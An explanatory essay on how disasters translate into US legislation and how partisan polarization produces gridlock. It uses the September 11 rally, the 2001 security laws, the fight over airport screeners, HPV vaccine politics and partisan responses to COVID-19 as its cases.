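# Partisan polarization of disaster responses and legislative gridlock

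## How disasters normally lead to laws, and where parties can break the chain

The partisan polarization of a disaster response is the process by which the leaders and voters of rival parties come to disagree about how serious a disaster is, who caused it and what the government should do about it. Legislative gridlock is the failure to change a law even though a majority of legislators, or of the public, prefers some change. The two often occur together in the United States, where a bill needs the consent of several separately elected bodies and two parties hold nearly every seat in all of them. Neither is inevitable. American disasters have led to some laws that almost nobody in Congress opposed, and to party disputes that outlasted the damage by decades.

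### From disaster to statute

When a disaster leads to a lasting law, events tend to follow a familiar order. The press, the public and officials notice the same problem at about the same time, and enough of them accept one explanation of its cause. Someone then makes a proposal that fits that explanation, and it wins the votes it needs at each stage of lawmaking. For the law to last, later legislatures must fund it and officials must enforce it.

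California's earthquakes are a fairly clear example, which the political scientist Thomas Birkland described in a 2005 lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*. After the earthquakes of 1906 and 1925, civic boosters mostly denied the danger. That was harder to do in 1933, when an earthquake at Long Beach wrecked school buildings close to Los Angeles. The same year, the state passed the Field Act, which required safer schools.

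This order is a simplification. Birkland warned that some steps never happen, others come out of turn, and the process often stops before the end. John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which shaped much of the later research, described three "streams" that run through government side by side rather than a sequence of steps. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds proposed solutions. The politics stream holds the partisan make-up of government, the wishes of interest groups and the national mood as politicians perceive it. A new law becomes possible when the three meet, during what Kingdon called a window of opportunity. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to a 1972 theory of organizations, in which problems, solutions and people with decisions to make exist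 independently and combine in unpredictable ways.

If solutions exist independently of problems, the remedy proposed after a disaster often predates it, and legislators may already have taken sides on it. Attention alone doesn't change their minds. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) points out that attention can shift dramatically from one week to the next, but policy may change dramatically only when policymakers are both willing and able to solve the problem.

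### Focusing events

Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful, widely noticed event, such as a disaster, that puts a problem on the political agenda. The agenda is the short list of matters to which officials are giving serious attention. Accumulating statistics can put a problem there too, but Kingdon thought they were often not enough without a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience.

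Birkland tightened the definition of a focusing event so that researchers could measure it. Under his definition, the event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, has harm that falls or could fall on a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies this definition to COVID-19. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention a disaster will draw.

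The pandemic fits this definition badly. It was rare and plainly harmful, but it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and American health officials knew of the virus at least a week before the general public did. It still took over Congress's agenda, so the criteria describe the typical case but are not strict requirements. The last criterion is especially relevant here because leaders who learn of a danger before their voters do can prepare an account of it.

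Disasters fairly reliably draw attention to a problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. Interest groups often respond by trying to expand or contain the issue. New laws follow far less often. In their review of the research, DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters fail to set off a strong mobilization, and that a single event tends not to open a policy window by itself. Windows open as experience with the same problem accumulates. For example, Congress created the federal earthquake program in 1977, thirteen years after the great Alaska earthquake first prompted the idea, and it had several later earthquakes in mind when it acted.

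Two industrial accidents led to different legislative results. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, and the next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, ending a fourteen-year deadlock. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results, which Birkland, in *After Disaster*, links to an already polarized debate. That debate was between supporters and opponents of nuclear power rather than simply Republicans and Democrats, but in partisan disputes too, a new event can give both sides more to argue with. DeLeo and colleagues make a similar point about school shootings, which draw attention but seldom change policy because advocates on each side quickly promote their own version of the problem.

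Hurricanes and earthquakes have influenced legislation differently, though neither is a party issue to begin with. In his lecture, Birkland matches a long series of laws to particular earthquakes, most of them Californian, but he could name only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, with a comparable influence on state policy. He attributes the difference partly to the number of specialists pressing for action. A large community of engineers and seismologists had been pushing for a national earthquake program and knew what it should contain, whereas the hurricane specialists were few and got their own small federal program only in 2004. It also mattered that large earthquakes kept striking one state and that the remedy was better construction, while protection against hurricanes relies on restricting where people may build, which is generally unpopular.

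A list that starts from laws and works back to disasters leaves out the disasters that no law followed. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) starts from disasters instead. It compares storms, floods and other natural hazards in 85 countries in 2007–2011 with changes in policy by 2011–2015, measured by governments' own progress scores, from 1 to 5, on 22 kinds of preparation. Some improvement was reported by 63 countries. But countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters, compared with their own past, improved no more than the rest, and the relationship was if anything slightly negative. This undercuts the common assumption that a bad enough disaster forces reform. The study does not rule out cases like the *Exxon Valdez*, because governments graded themselves and an average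 over 22 activities can hide a single important law. Chile also reported a large improvement after heavy losses.

The kind of law that passes also matters. Congress enacted eleven laws in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020. The first, which provided $8.3 billion in emergency money, was signed two days after it was introduced. DeLeo and colleagues observe that these laws paid for relief, testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programs, and did not try to prevent the next pandemic. This preference for relief predates COVID-19. Birkland and Waterman note that presidents and members of Congress enjoy claiming credit for the money they send to stricken places. Prevention earns them less credit. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland reports that from 1988 to mid-1996 the main federal fund for reducing future damage spent less than 2 percent as much as general disaster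 relief.

The parties also need to agree on less to pass relief. A legislator can vote to rebuild houses without deciding whether the builder, the governor or the weather was to blame, so a lopsided vote for relief is weak evidence that the parties agree on anything else.

Even a law that passes may have no effect. Congress created a flood insurance program in 1956, but it never started because the House refused to fund it. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) began Project Impact, which helped towns prepare for disasters. Supporters credited it with keeping damage in Seattle light during an earthquake in early 2001. The Bush administration ended the project that year, calling it ineffective, and an attempt in Congress to restore $25 million for it failed. Birkland thinks the project was easy to end because it began as an initiative of FEMA's director, not a mandate from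 Congress, and had few local champions.

### What it means for parties to be polarized

Commentators use "polarization" for several different things, and a disaster can affect one of them without touching the others.

Issue polarization is the distance between the parties' positions on a question of policy or fact. It grows, for example, when Democrats move toward stricter coastal building rules and Republicans toward looser ones.

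Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, whatever the issue. For example, a parent might be unhappy to see a daughter marry someone from the other party, even if the two families agree about taxes.

Sorting is when people make their views and party match. A Democrat who opposes gun control can sort by becoming a Republican or by changing his mind about guns.

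Sorting, in which voters move to the party that shares their views, can make a country look more extreme than it is. Suppose that 100 voters belong to two parties of 50, and that half of each party favors a flood levy. The partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who give the same answer to a survey question, is zero. If voters then switch parties until 45 of the 50 members of one party favor the levy and 5 of the 50 in the other do, the gap grows to 80 points, even though nobody has changed their mind and the country is still evenly split.

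These differences affect lawmaking. Parties that disagree about a levy can settle on a smaller one. Mutual dislike is harder to bargain over, because it gives politicians a reason to deny the other side a success even when both want the same thing. Sorting removes the legislators and voters in the middle, such as coastal Republicans and rural Democrats, who used to put such bargains together.

### The rules a bill has to satisfy

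A federal bill must pass both chambers of Congress in identical form. In the House of Representatives, which has 435 members, a simple majority of those voting is enough to pass a bill, but getting a vote is often harder. The Speaker and other majority-party leaders decide which bills reach the floor and, through the Rules Committee, which amendments members may offer. Members can use a discharge petition to force a vote without the leaders' consent, but it takes 218 signatures, so some members of the majority have to defy their leaders.

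The Senate has 100 members and also passes bills by simple majority. But it must first end debate, and for most bills that takes cloture, a vote that usually needs 60 senators. A party rarely holds 60 seats, so the minority party can stop most bills if its members vote together. A special budget procedure lets some tax and spending bills pass with a simple majority. Congress can use it to fund levees, but not to regulate who may build behind them. The Senate majority leader controls the schedule much as the Speaker does in the House.

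The president may then sign the bill or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Most programs also need a separate spending law before they can do anything, a requirement that blocked the 1956 flood insurance program. Political scientists have built a formal model of gridlock from these thresholds, which can let 41 senators block a change that 59 want.

States can act without waiting for the federal government. The Constitution leaves them broad powers over health, safety, land use and construction. California used these powers to rewrite its rules for schools, and Florida used them to strengthen its building code after Hurricane Andrew. State laws also often meet less resistance because in many states one party holds the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. But states can also move in opposite directions, as they have on guns. Congress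 can impose a single rule through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, but it must first pass that law.

### Where party conflict enters

Parties can interrupt this sequence at any point. While the public is still working out how much to worry, a president's supporters may hear from their own side that the danger is slight, while the other party's supporters hear that it is grave. The parties may also disagree about the cause. Nearly every disaster can be explained in more than one way (for the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Birkland lists an act of God, a drunk captain and government interference), and each party has reason to prefer the explanation that embarrasses its opponents. A proposal can divide people who agreed about the cause, especially if it is an old one that half of them have always disliked. In Congress, opponents don't need to defeat a bill outright,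 because the chance to pass it lasts only while the public and the press are still thinking about the disaster. A Speaker can decline to schedule a vote, or 41 senators can decline to end debate, until attention fades. If the law does pass, the next president or the next Congress may underfund it.

These openings exist after every disaster, but parties use them only after some. Congress passed its first laws in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, within days and with almost no votes against. In March 2020 the Senate approved the CARES Act, a $2 trillion relief package, by 96 votes to none, but by the end of the year Republicans and Democrats were far apart on how dangerous the virus was and what people should do about it. The Senate needed 60 votes for cloture throughout this period, so its rules can't explain the difference. The death toll can't explain it either, since the pandemic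 killed far more Americans than the attacks did. The puzzle is why some disasters bring the parties together long enough to pass a law, while others that are no less deadly leave them further apart.

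## The rally after September 11

In the Gallup poll that ended the day before the attacks of September 11, 2001, 51 percent of Americans approved of President George W. Bush's job performance. Five days later the figure was 86 percent, and by September 22 it was 90 percent, the highest rating Gallup had ever recorded for a president. The jump was the largest known rally effect, a sharp, temporary rise in support for a leader after a national crisis. Within ten weeks of the attacks, Congress authorized a war, bailed out the airlines, expanded the government's surveillance powers and put the government in charge of airport screening. The rally alone may not explain these laws, because the parties fought over who should employ airport screeners while Bush's approval was still above 80 percent.

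### What sets off a rally

The political scientist John Mueller introduced the idea of a rally event in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970), which used some 300 Gallup readings from 1945 to 1969 to explain why presidents gain and lose support. He defined it as an event that is international, directly involves the United States and particularly the president, and is "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". Mueller included the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 because the public seemed to react to good and bad events in about the same way.

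Later research narrowed the list of events thought to produce rallies. *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson 2003) reports that Richard Brody extended the record through the Reagan years and found that Soviet summits and major developments in ongoing wars were as likely to precede a fall in approval as a rise. By contrast, more than three-quarters of 45 sudden military interventions, big diplomatic moves and dramatic technological developments set off rallies.

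Most rallies are small. Brody (2000), in *International Crises and Public Support for President Clinton*, cites a study of fifty crises between 1953 and 1991 in which approval rose by 3.8 percent on average. Gallup (2001) lists sixteen rallies of at least ten points since Pearl Harbor, which lasted between 5 and 41 weeks, except for the newest, which had no end date yet. Before September 11, the largest was 18 points, at the start of the Gulf War in 1991. No hurricane, earthquake or industrial accident appears on the list, so the rally after September 11 was an unusual reaction to a disaster at home.

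### Patriotic feeling or a silent opposition

Mueller attributed rallies to the patriotism that a foreign threat awakens. The American president is both head of government, like a prime minister, and head of state, like a monarch. In a crisis, people who dislike his policies may still support him as a symbol of the country.

Brody and Catherine Shapiro proposed a rival explanation in 1991, in which the public follows its politicians. They argued that a rally occurs only when the president's account of the crisis has no competitor, other political leaders support him or stay silent, and journalists don't look for criticism elsewhere. Most Americans know little about foreign affairs, so they rely on their own party's leaders to tell them whether the president is handling a crisis well. Criticism from opposition leaders gives their voters a reason to withhold support, but without it those voters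 hear only the president's side and give him the benefit of the doubt. This would also explain why domestic events seldom produce rallies, since members of Congress have a motive and a platform for contesting what a president does at home.

Brody tested the idea on a crisis in February 1998, when Iraq obstructed United Nations arms inspectors and President Clinton prepared air strikes. Republican leaders complained within days that his aims were unclear, and none of the three national polling series that covered the crisis showed a rally. The theory predicts this result, but it was not a very hard test, because Iraq had not attacked the United States and Clinton had fewer people left to win over. Gallup had already recorded a ten-point rise in his approval in January, when the Monica Lewinsky scandal broke.

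Hetherington and Nelson object that Brody and Shapiro may have the causation backwards, and that politicians may keep quiet because the public has already rallied. In 1979, the day after Iranians took Americans hostage in Tehran, the Republican presidential candidate John Connally criticized President Carter. The public response was so hostile that Connally reversed himself and called on everyone to stand behind the president. Democratic leaders in Congress similarly backed down after criticizing the 1983 invasion of Grenada.

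The effects of patriotism and of opposition leaders' restraint are hard to separate after September 11, because Democratic leaders backed Bush at once and both explanations therefore predict a rally. A better test would be an attack after which the opposition criticized the president and the public rallied anyway. Still, it is hard to believe that congressional restraint alone changed the opinions of a third of the country in under a week. Hetherington and Nelson conclude that patriotism explains why the rally began and that the behavior of opposition leaders explains much of how long it lasted. Brody himself expected later research to find that both mattered.

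A less emotional explanation, which Colaresi (2007) argues for in *The Benefit of the Doubt*, is that backing the president can be rational for people with limited information. Colaresi also reports that the size of rallies varies with factors such as divided government and trust in government.

A military strike doesn't guarantee a rally. Nearly three months after the United States and Israel launched strikes on Iran in 2026, Cassier (2026), in *The myth of rally round the flag*, reported that most Americans disapproved of President Trump's handling of the conflict. Cassier suggests that the rally effect may be more myth than reality, but that goes too far given the rally in 2001.

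### Who rallied, and for how long

A month before the attacks, 89 percent of Republicans approved of Bush, compared with 53 percent of independents and 28 percent of Democrats. On September 21 the figures were 98, 91 and 84 percent. Approval rose by 56 points among Democrats and only 9 among Republicans, but Republican approval could have risen by at most 11. In each group, roughly four-fifths of the people who had not approved of Bush before the attacks were won over, so by this measure the rally was about equally strong in all three.

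Baum (2002), in *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon*, expects this lopsided pattern in most rallies because a president's own party has few disapprovers left to convert. Baum also asks why Bush's rally was nearly three times the size of Franklin Roosevelt's after Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt's high starting approval of 72 percent explains only part of the difference. When he rose to 84 percent, he gained fewer than half of the people who did not already approve of him, while Bush gained about seven in ten within days.

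People also rallied for different reasons. The Monkey Cage (2008) describes political scientist Jonathan Ladd's analysis of a survey that questioned the same people in 2000 and 2002. Those who followed politics least rated Bush more highly in the second survey, whatever their views on defense policy. Those who followed politics more closely rallied less, and mostly if they already agreed with him on defense.

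Bush's approval declined slowly by the standards of earlier rallies. It took nearly six months to fall to 80 percent and was still 68 percent in November 2002. Almost all of the early losses came from outside his party. By October 2002 he had lost 3 points among Republicans since the peak and 39 among Democrats. The partisan gap in approval fell from 61 points before the attacks to 14 just after them, but had grown to 50 a year later. Hetherington and Nelson link this to the comments of Democratic leaders, who mostly supported Bush on terrorism but criticized him on energy, corporate scandals and the economy.

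Trust in government followed a similar course but fell faster. The share of Americans who trusted the government to do what was right always or most of the time rose from 30 percent in March 2001 to 64 percent two weeks after the attacks, then fell to 49 percent by December and close to its old level by the following July. One reason is that Americans had become much more willing to trust the government on security but hardly more willing to trust it on anything else. In an ABC News poll in January 2002, 69 percent gave a trusting answer when the question mentioned national security and the war on terrorism, compared with 38 percent when it mentioned matters such as health care and education. Identification with the Republican Party didn't rise in the weeks after the attacks.

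### Four laws in ten weeks

Republicans held the House in 2001 and Democrats held the Senate, so no bill could pass without the support of leaders from both parties. Congress passed four major bills before Thanksgiving.

| Law | Final Senate vote | Final House vote | Bush signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | 98–0, September 14 | 420–1, September 14 | September 18 |
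| Airline aid | 96–1, September 21 | 356–54, September 21 | September 22 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 98–1, October 25 | 357–66, October 24 | October 26 |
| Aviation and Transportation Security Act | Voice vote, November 16 | 410–9, November 16 | November 19 |

Congress authorized the president to use military force against anyone he determined had planned, carried out or aided the attacks, or had sheltered those who did. The White House had first asked for authority to preempt future terrorism in general, but congressional negotiators refused. Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, cast the only vote against the authorization.

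The airline law offered $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees to an industry that the government had grounded for days. The parties already disagreed over what the law should include. *House Voting on the Airline Bailout Bill* (Gutt, 2001) describes a Democratic motion to add 18 months of health insurance for laid-off airline workers and to have the Federal Aviation Administration conduct airport screening. The House rejected the motion, then passed the aid.

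The USA PATRIOT Act, which Bush signed 45 days after the attacks, made it easier for investigators to watch suspects and share what they learned. It let them follow a foreign intelligence suspect from one telephone to another under a single court order, delay telling people about a search of their property, and obtain business records through a court order in terrorism investigations. It also tightened the rules against money laundering and authorized tripling the staff on the northern border.

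### What made the speed possible

The attackers were foreign, and neither party had voters, donors or policies to protect by disputing who was responsible. The question of whether American officials should have prevented the attacks was more divisive, but Congress left most of it to a later commission.

Much of the Patriot Act's content was ready before the attacks. The Justice Department had wanted several of the act's surveillance powers for years, and Congress had rejected some of them after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Attorney General John Ashcroft could therefore send Congress a long proposal just over a week after the attacks. This roughly matches the situation Kingdon described, in which a solution exists before the event that makes it passable.

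Leaders then shortened the usual review. The Senate's version reached the floor without a committee vote and passed 96–1 on October 11. The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a narrower bill, but House leaders replaced it with a text based largely on the Senate's, which passed 337–79 the next day, according to Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 382* (2001). After negotiators settled the differences, the House took up the final bill under suspension of the rules, which bars floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. ProPublica (2001) lists one hour of House debate, followed by Senate passage without changes.

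Doubters also received a sunset clause as a concession. Such a clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. Much of the act's surveillance title was to expire on December 31, 2005, according to the summary in Voteview's *Key Vote 107th Congress > House > Vote 394* (2001). A legislator who worried about civil liberties but was unwilling to oppose an antiterrorism bill in October 2001 could vote for four years of new powers and argue later about extending them. The money-laundering title had a weaker clause, which would end it only if Congress passed a resolution.

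### The fight over airport screeners

Before the attacks, airlines hired private companies to screen passengers. On October 11 the Senate voted 100–0 for a bill that made screeners federal employees. Tom DeLay, a Republican leader in the House, promised to fight it.

Both sides wanted stricter screening. James Oberstar, the Minnesota Democrat who sponsored the Senate's plan in the House, told colleagues that passengers needed to see "the badge of the federal government", VOA reported. House Republicans wanted federal supervision of private contractors. Don Young, the Alaska Republican behind the House bill, argued that 28,000 new federal jobs would not catch terrorists and amounted to creeping big government, according to the aviation journalist David Field. The administration also warned that private companies might leave before the government was ready to replace them.

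On November 1 the House rejected the Senate's plan by 218 votes to 214, then passed its own bill by 286 to 139. The Senate plan would have passed if three opponents had switched sides, and PBS NewsHour's *Bid to Speed Security Legislation Stalls* (2001) noted that its passage would have sent the bill directly to Bush. Libby Quaid's *Emerson sides against Bush, Republicans* reported that Bush and Ashcroft each telephoned Jo Ann Emerson, a Missouri Republican who backed federal screeners, but she still voted against Bush's position.

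*For some in GOP, union members' political leanings are the greater security risk*, an article in the Michigan Building Trades' union newspaper, called the close vote largely party-line and blamed Republican hostility to unions. The newspaper had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible. Federal employees can usually join unions, and their unions mostly support Democrats. The parties had disagreed about the size of the federal workforce long before the attacks. The later vote looked less partisan because the 286 votes in favor far exceeded the number of House Republicans. Once the Senate's plan had failed, dozens of Democrats evidently chose to support the Republican bill rather than oppose airport security.

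The dispute lasted two more weeks. Field reports that House Republicans lost their leverage when the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, said that Bush would sign any security bill the two chambers agreed on. Repeated mistakes by private screeners had also weakened their position. The compromise was closer to the Senate's plan. It made most screeners federal employees but let airports apply to return to private screeners after three years. Government Executive's *Both sides claim victory in airport security agreement* (2001) reported that both parties were pleased with it. Only nine House members, all Republicans, voted against the final bill.

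### Union rights and the 2002 campaign

A longer conflict over federal employees followed in 2002. In June, Bush proposed a Department of Homeland Security that would combine 22 agencies with about 170,000 workers. Some Democrats had promoted the idea before he accepted it. He wanted the power to set aside civil service rules and suspend collective bargaining on grounds of national security. Most Senate Democrats supported the department but wanted to limit those powers.

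The House passed a homeland security bill in July. In the Senate, neither side could reach the 60 votes needed for cloture, and senators went home to campaign without passing a bill. Bush accused the Senate of caring more about special interests than about security. In Georgia, Republicans used the homeland security votes against Max Cleland, a Democratic senator who had lost three limbs in Vietnam, and he lost his seat.

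Republicans gained seats in both chambers of Congress in the 2002 midterms. Hetherington and Nelson say no president's party had done this in a first-term midterm since 1934, and they attribute the result mainly to Bush's decision to use his popularity in the campaign. Senate Democrats gave up most of their demands on the homeland security bill within two weeks of the election, and the Senate passed it 90–9 on November 19.

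In this case the rally gave the president's party a reason to prolong a disagreement. Bush was much more popular than his party, so an election about security suited Republicans better than an early compromise would have. Some of them may have wanted the department more than a campaign issue, but they didn't have to choose until after the election.

### Did Congress examine the laws properly?

The main objection to legislating this quickly is that members vote for bills they haven't read or thought through. Russ Feingold of Wisconsin, the only senator to vote against the USA PATRIOT Act, tried to narrow it on October 11, but the Senate set aside every amendment he brought to a vote. In the House, the committee that knew the subject best had agreed on a text that never reached the floor.

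Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, defended the final bill. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record (2001), he acknowledged misgivings and said he had accepted some of the administration's proposals to keep the bill moving. In return, he argued, negotiators had added checks that Ashcroft's first draft lacked, and had improved the bill further in the two weeks before the final vote. The drop in House no votes from 79 to 66 modestly supports this claim. Leahy could also argue that the bill was urgent, since nobody in October 2001 knew whether another attack was coming, and a slower Congress would have left investigators with the old rules for longer.

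Later events supported the critics on some points and the use of a sunset clause on others. A deadline didn't guarantee careful revision, but it did make Congress revisit the surveillance powers. In December 2005, with those powers about to lapse, senators from both parties blocked a renewal that they thought had too few safeguards. The version that passed in March 2006 made most of the powers permanent, but also ordered an audit of national security letters, which are demands for records that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. The 2001 act had loosened the rules for these letters and set no expiry date for the change. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2007 that the FBI had repeatedly misused them. The authorization of force, another hurried decision, also had no expiry date. Congress left it in place, and presidents of both parties cited it for operations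 against groups that did not exist in 2001.

### When a rally leads to legislation

The screener dispute is a useful comparison with the USA PATRIOT Act because the president, Congress and enemy were the same, and Bush's approval was still extremely high. The bills differed in the remedy they proposed. Surveillance divided members within both parties, while the number of unionized federal employees divided Democrats from Republicans. A rally seems to help a bill most when the bill doesn't reopen an old party dispute, or when its sponsors can remove the part that does.

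It also needs opposition leaders who see more risk in obstructing than in cooperating, and who get something for their support. In 2001 Democrats controlled the Senate and could bargain for limits and expiry dates. By the autumn of 2002 an election was close and Republicans could gain from the disagreement, so the president had more trouble getting a bill through even though he was still popular. The proposal also has to be nearly ready, because the willingness to compromise can disappear well before the president's popularity does.

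Congress can pass major bipartisan legislation in a crisis without a large rally. The Senate passed the CARES Act without a dissenting vote in March 2020, when Trump's approval rose by only a few points. The law mostly distributed money, which both parties were willing to do. Support for measures that regulate people's behavior, or that enlarge a workforce one party distrusts, depends much more on what party leaders say about the danger and the remedy.

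## How party leaders shape what their voters fear: COVID-19

Federal health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for children in the 1990s and the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine in 2006. Both viruses spread through sex. Hepatitis B can cause liver cancer, and HPV is the main cause of cervical cancer. States added the hepatitis B vaccine to the shots children need for school, and hardly anyone objected. Dozens of state legislatures considered requiring the HPV vaccine, and all but one rejected the idea. Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, attributes the difference to how the public first heard of each vaccine. If he is right, a disease's own characteristics don't determine whether Republicans and Democrats will disagree about it, and COVID-19 might have caused as little conflict as hepatitis B did.

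### Hepatitis B and HPV

Public health boards usually decide which vaccines schools require, under powers that state legislatures gave them long ago. The boards handled hepatitis B this way, and most parents could learn about the vaccine from their child's pediatrician.

Merck, the maker of the HPV vaccine Gardasil, took a faster and more public route because it wanted to establish its product before GlaxoSmithKline's rival vaccine reached the market. It sought fast-track approval, which the Food and Drug Administration reserves for treatments of serious diseases. Because the disease in this case was cervical cancer, the agency at first approved the vaccine only for girls and women. Merck then sponsored a national campaign to persuade legislatures to require it.

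Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, describe how Merck's campaign for its HPV vaccine went wrong. Merck paid for lobbying by Women in Government, a group known for promoting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Merck also contributed to the election campaigns of Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, who ordered schools to require the vaccine. Reporters discovered the contributions and then the lobbying, and the Texas legislature repealed Perry's order before anyone had received a shot under it. Many parents therefore first heard of the vaccine through a fight over teenage sex, parental rights and corporate money.

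Kahan argues that people adopt the view of a risk that prevails in their social group, partly to stay on good terms with its members. In experiments, people who valued traditional gender roles and family autonomy saw more danger in the HPV vaccine than egalitarians did, and their views diverged further after both groups read the same balanced information. Both groups tended to trust the experts when there were no signs of a conflict between groups.

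The experiments support this mechanism better than the history does, because we can't observe what would have happened in 2006 without Merck's campaign. Kahan contrasts hepatitis B coverage of about 90 percent with the 33 percent of adolescent girls who had completed the HPV series by 2013, but schools required the hepatitis B vaccine and mostly didn't require the HPV vaccine. A vaccine for girls alone was also a more awkward proposal than one for all children. Still, religious conservative groups opposed the mandate, and had said they would not oppose the HPV vaccine if states left it voluntary.

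### What happens when a voter hears a cue

An elite cue is a signal from a party leader, official or allied commentator from which supporters learn what people like them think. The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of how cues work in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. He argued that most people hold a loose collection of considerations, or reasons to lean one way or the other, rather than finished opinions, and put an answer together when somebody asks.

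In Zaller's model, a person first has to receive a message, which is more likely if they follow politics. They then accept or reject it. People resist messages that clash with their loyalties, but only if they know enough to notice the clash, and the cue helps them notice. Finally, when a pollster calls, they answer from whichever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

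This can divide people who start out with the same views. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat each hold four reasons to think a virus dangerous and four to think it harmless. If each answers from a reason picked at random, each has a 50 percent chance of calling the virus dangerous. Both then hear six alarming messages from Democratic leaders and six reassuring ones from Republican leaders, and each accepts all six from their own party and two from the other as new reasons. The Republican now has 6 alarming reasons out of 16, so the chance of calling the virus dangerous falls to about 38 percent. The Democrat has 10 out of 16, so the chance rises to about 63 percent. If the leaders of both parties had sent alarming messages, each voter would have had 12 alarming reasons out of 16 and a 75 percent chance of calling the virus dangerous.

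The model predicts that when leaders disagree, the voters who follow politics most closely will diverge most, because they receive more messages and recognize who sent them. Zaller found this pattern in opinion on the Vietnam War. While leaders of both parties supported the war, attentive liberals and conservatives mostly supported it too. After the leaders split, attentive liberals turned against it in much larger numbers than attentive conservatives. Kahan similarly reports that the people who understand science best are often the most divided on a disputed risk.

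### The signals in 2020

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, roughly 85 percent of people in each party still had at least a fair amount of trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the government's main adviser on infectious disease, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*.

President Trump's public statements in February were mostly reassuring. He suggested that the virus would disappear, although he had already told the journalist Bob Woodward that it was deadlier than flu. In another recorded interview in March, he told Woodward that he liked to play the virus down to avoid a panic. He did declare a national emergency on March 13 and endorse social distancing three days later. But when he announced the CDC's new advice to wear masks in April, he added that he didn't expect to wear one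 himself. He also encouraged protests against restrictions in states with Democratic governors.

Democrats and Republicans in Congress also described the crisis differently. Jon Green and colleagues trained a computer model to predict a member's party from the text of a tweet about COVID-19. *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information* reports that the model was correct 76 percent of the time, compared with about half for random guessing. Democrats wrote more about threats to public health, personal safety and workers, while Republicans wrote more about China, businesses, blame and reopening the economy. *Meaningful messaging* (Box-Steffensmeier and Moses, 2021) found that the parties also differed in tone, and that tone affected how widely messages spread.

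The 76 percent figure overstates how much the parties disagreed about the facts, because a politician can tweet about small businesses without denying that the virus is dangerous. But it does mean that voters who followed only their own party's politicians would have come away with different ideas, depending on the party, of what the emergency was mainly about.

### What voters did

Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 American adults on March 20–23, 2020, about a week after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Their 2021 paper, *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, reports that Republicans and Democrats already differed in the policies they wanted and in how often they said they washed their hands and kept their distance. These differences remained after adjusting for many demographic and geographic characteristics.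 The paper contrasts them with the unity that often follows national crises. The researchers surveyed the same people repeatedly over the next year, and their 2022 book *Pandemic Politics* describes a lasting divide.

People may exaggerate their good habits to pollsters, perhaps more so if their party approves of those habits. Phone-location records avoid this problem. Using these records, Hunt Allcott and colleagues found in *Polarization and Public Health* (2020) that people practiced less social distancing in areas with more Republicans, holding constant population density, local cases and deaths, and public policies. Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues tracked 15 million smartphones and found 14 percent less distancing between March and May 2020 in counties that had voted for Trump in 2016. *The health costs of losing political representation*, which reviews this research, also cites evidence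 that party was the most important predictor of mask use and that local policies did not offset its effect.

Republicans remained less careful than Democrats even as people learned more about the virus. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) found that this gap persisted throughout the study, which used phone-location data and 13,334 survey responses from April 2020 to February 2021. The gap also appeared among people whose health put them at greater risk of death, which suggests that Republicans weren't less careful only because fewer of them were in danger.

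### Relief laws passed anyway

For most of this period, Congress agreed on relief. The Senate passed the CARES Act two days after Gadarian and colleagues finished the survey that found a partisan divide over social distancing.

| Relief law | Senate vote | House vote |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency health funding, March 2020 | 96–1 | 415–2 |
| Families First Act, March 2020 | 90–8 | 363–40 |
| CARES Act, March 2020 | 96–0 | Voice vote |
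| Small-business and hospital aid, April 2020 | Voice vote | 388–5 |
| Relief in the year-end spending law, December 2020 | 92–6 | 359–53 |
| American Rescue Plan, March 2021 | 50–49 | 220–211 |

The unanimous vote for the CARES Act followed a partisan fight. Senate Democrats twice blocked an earlier version, then won larger unemployment benefits, more money for hospitals and closer oversight of loans to corporations. Republicans held the Senate and the White House and Democrats held the House, so relief needed support from both parties, and both could claim credit for it.

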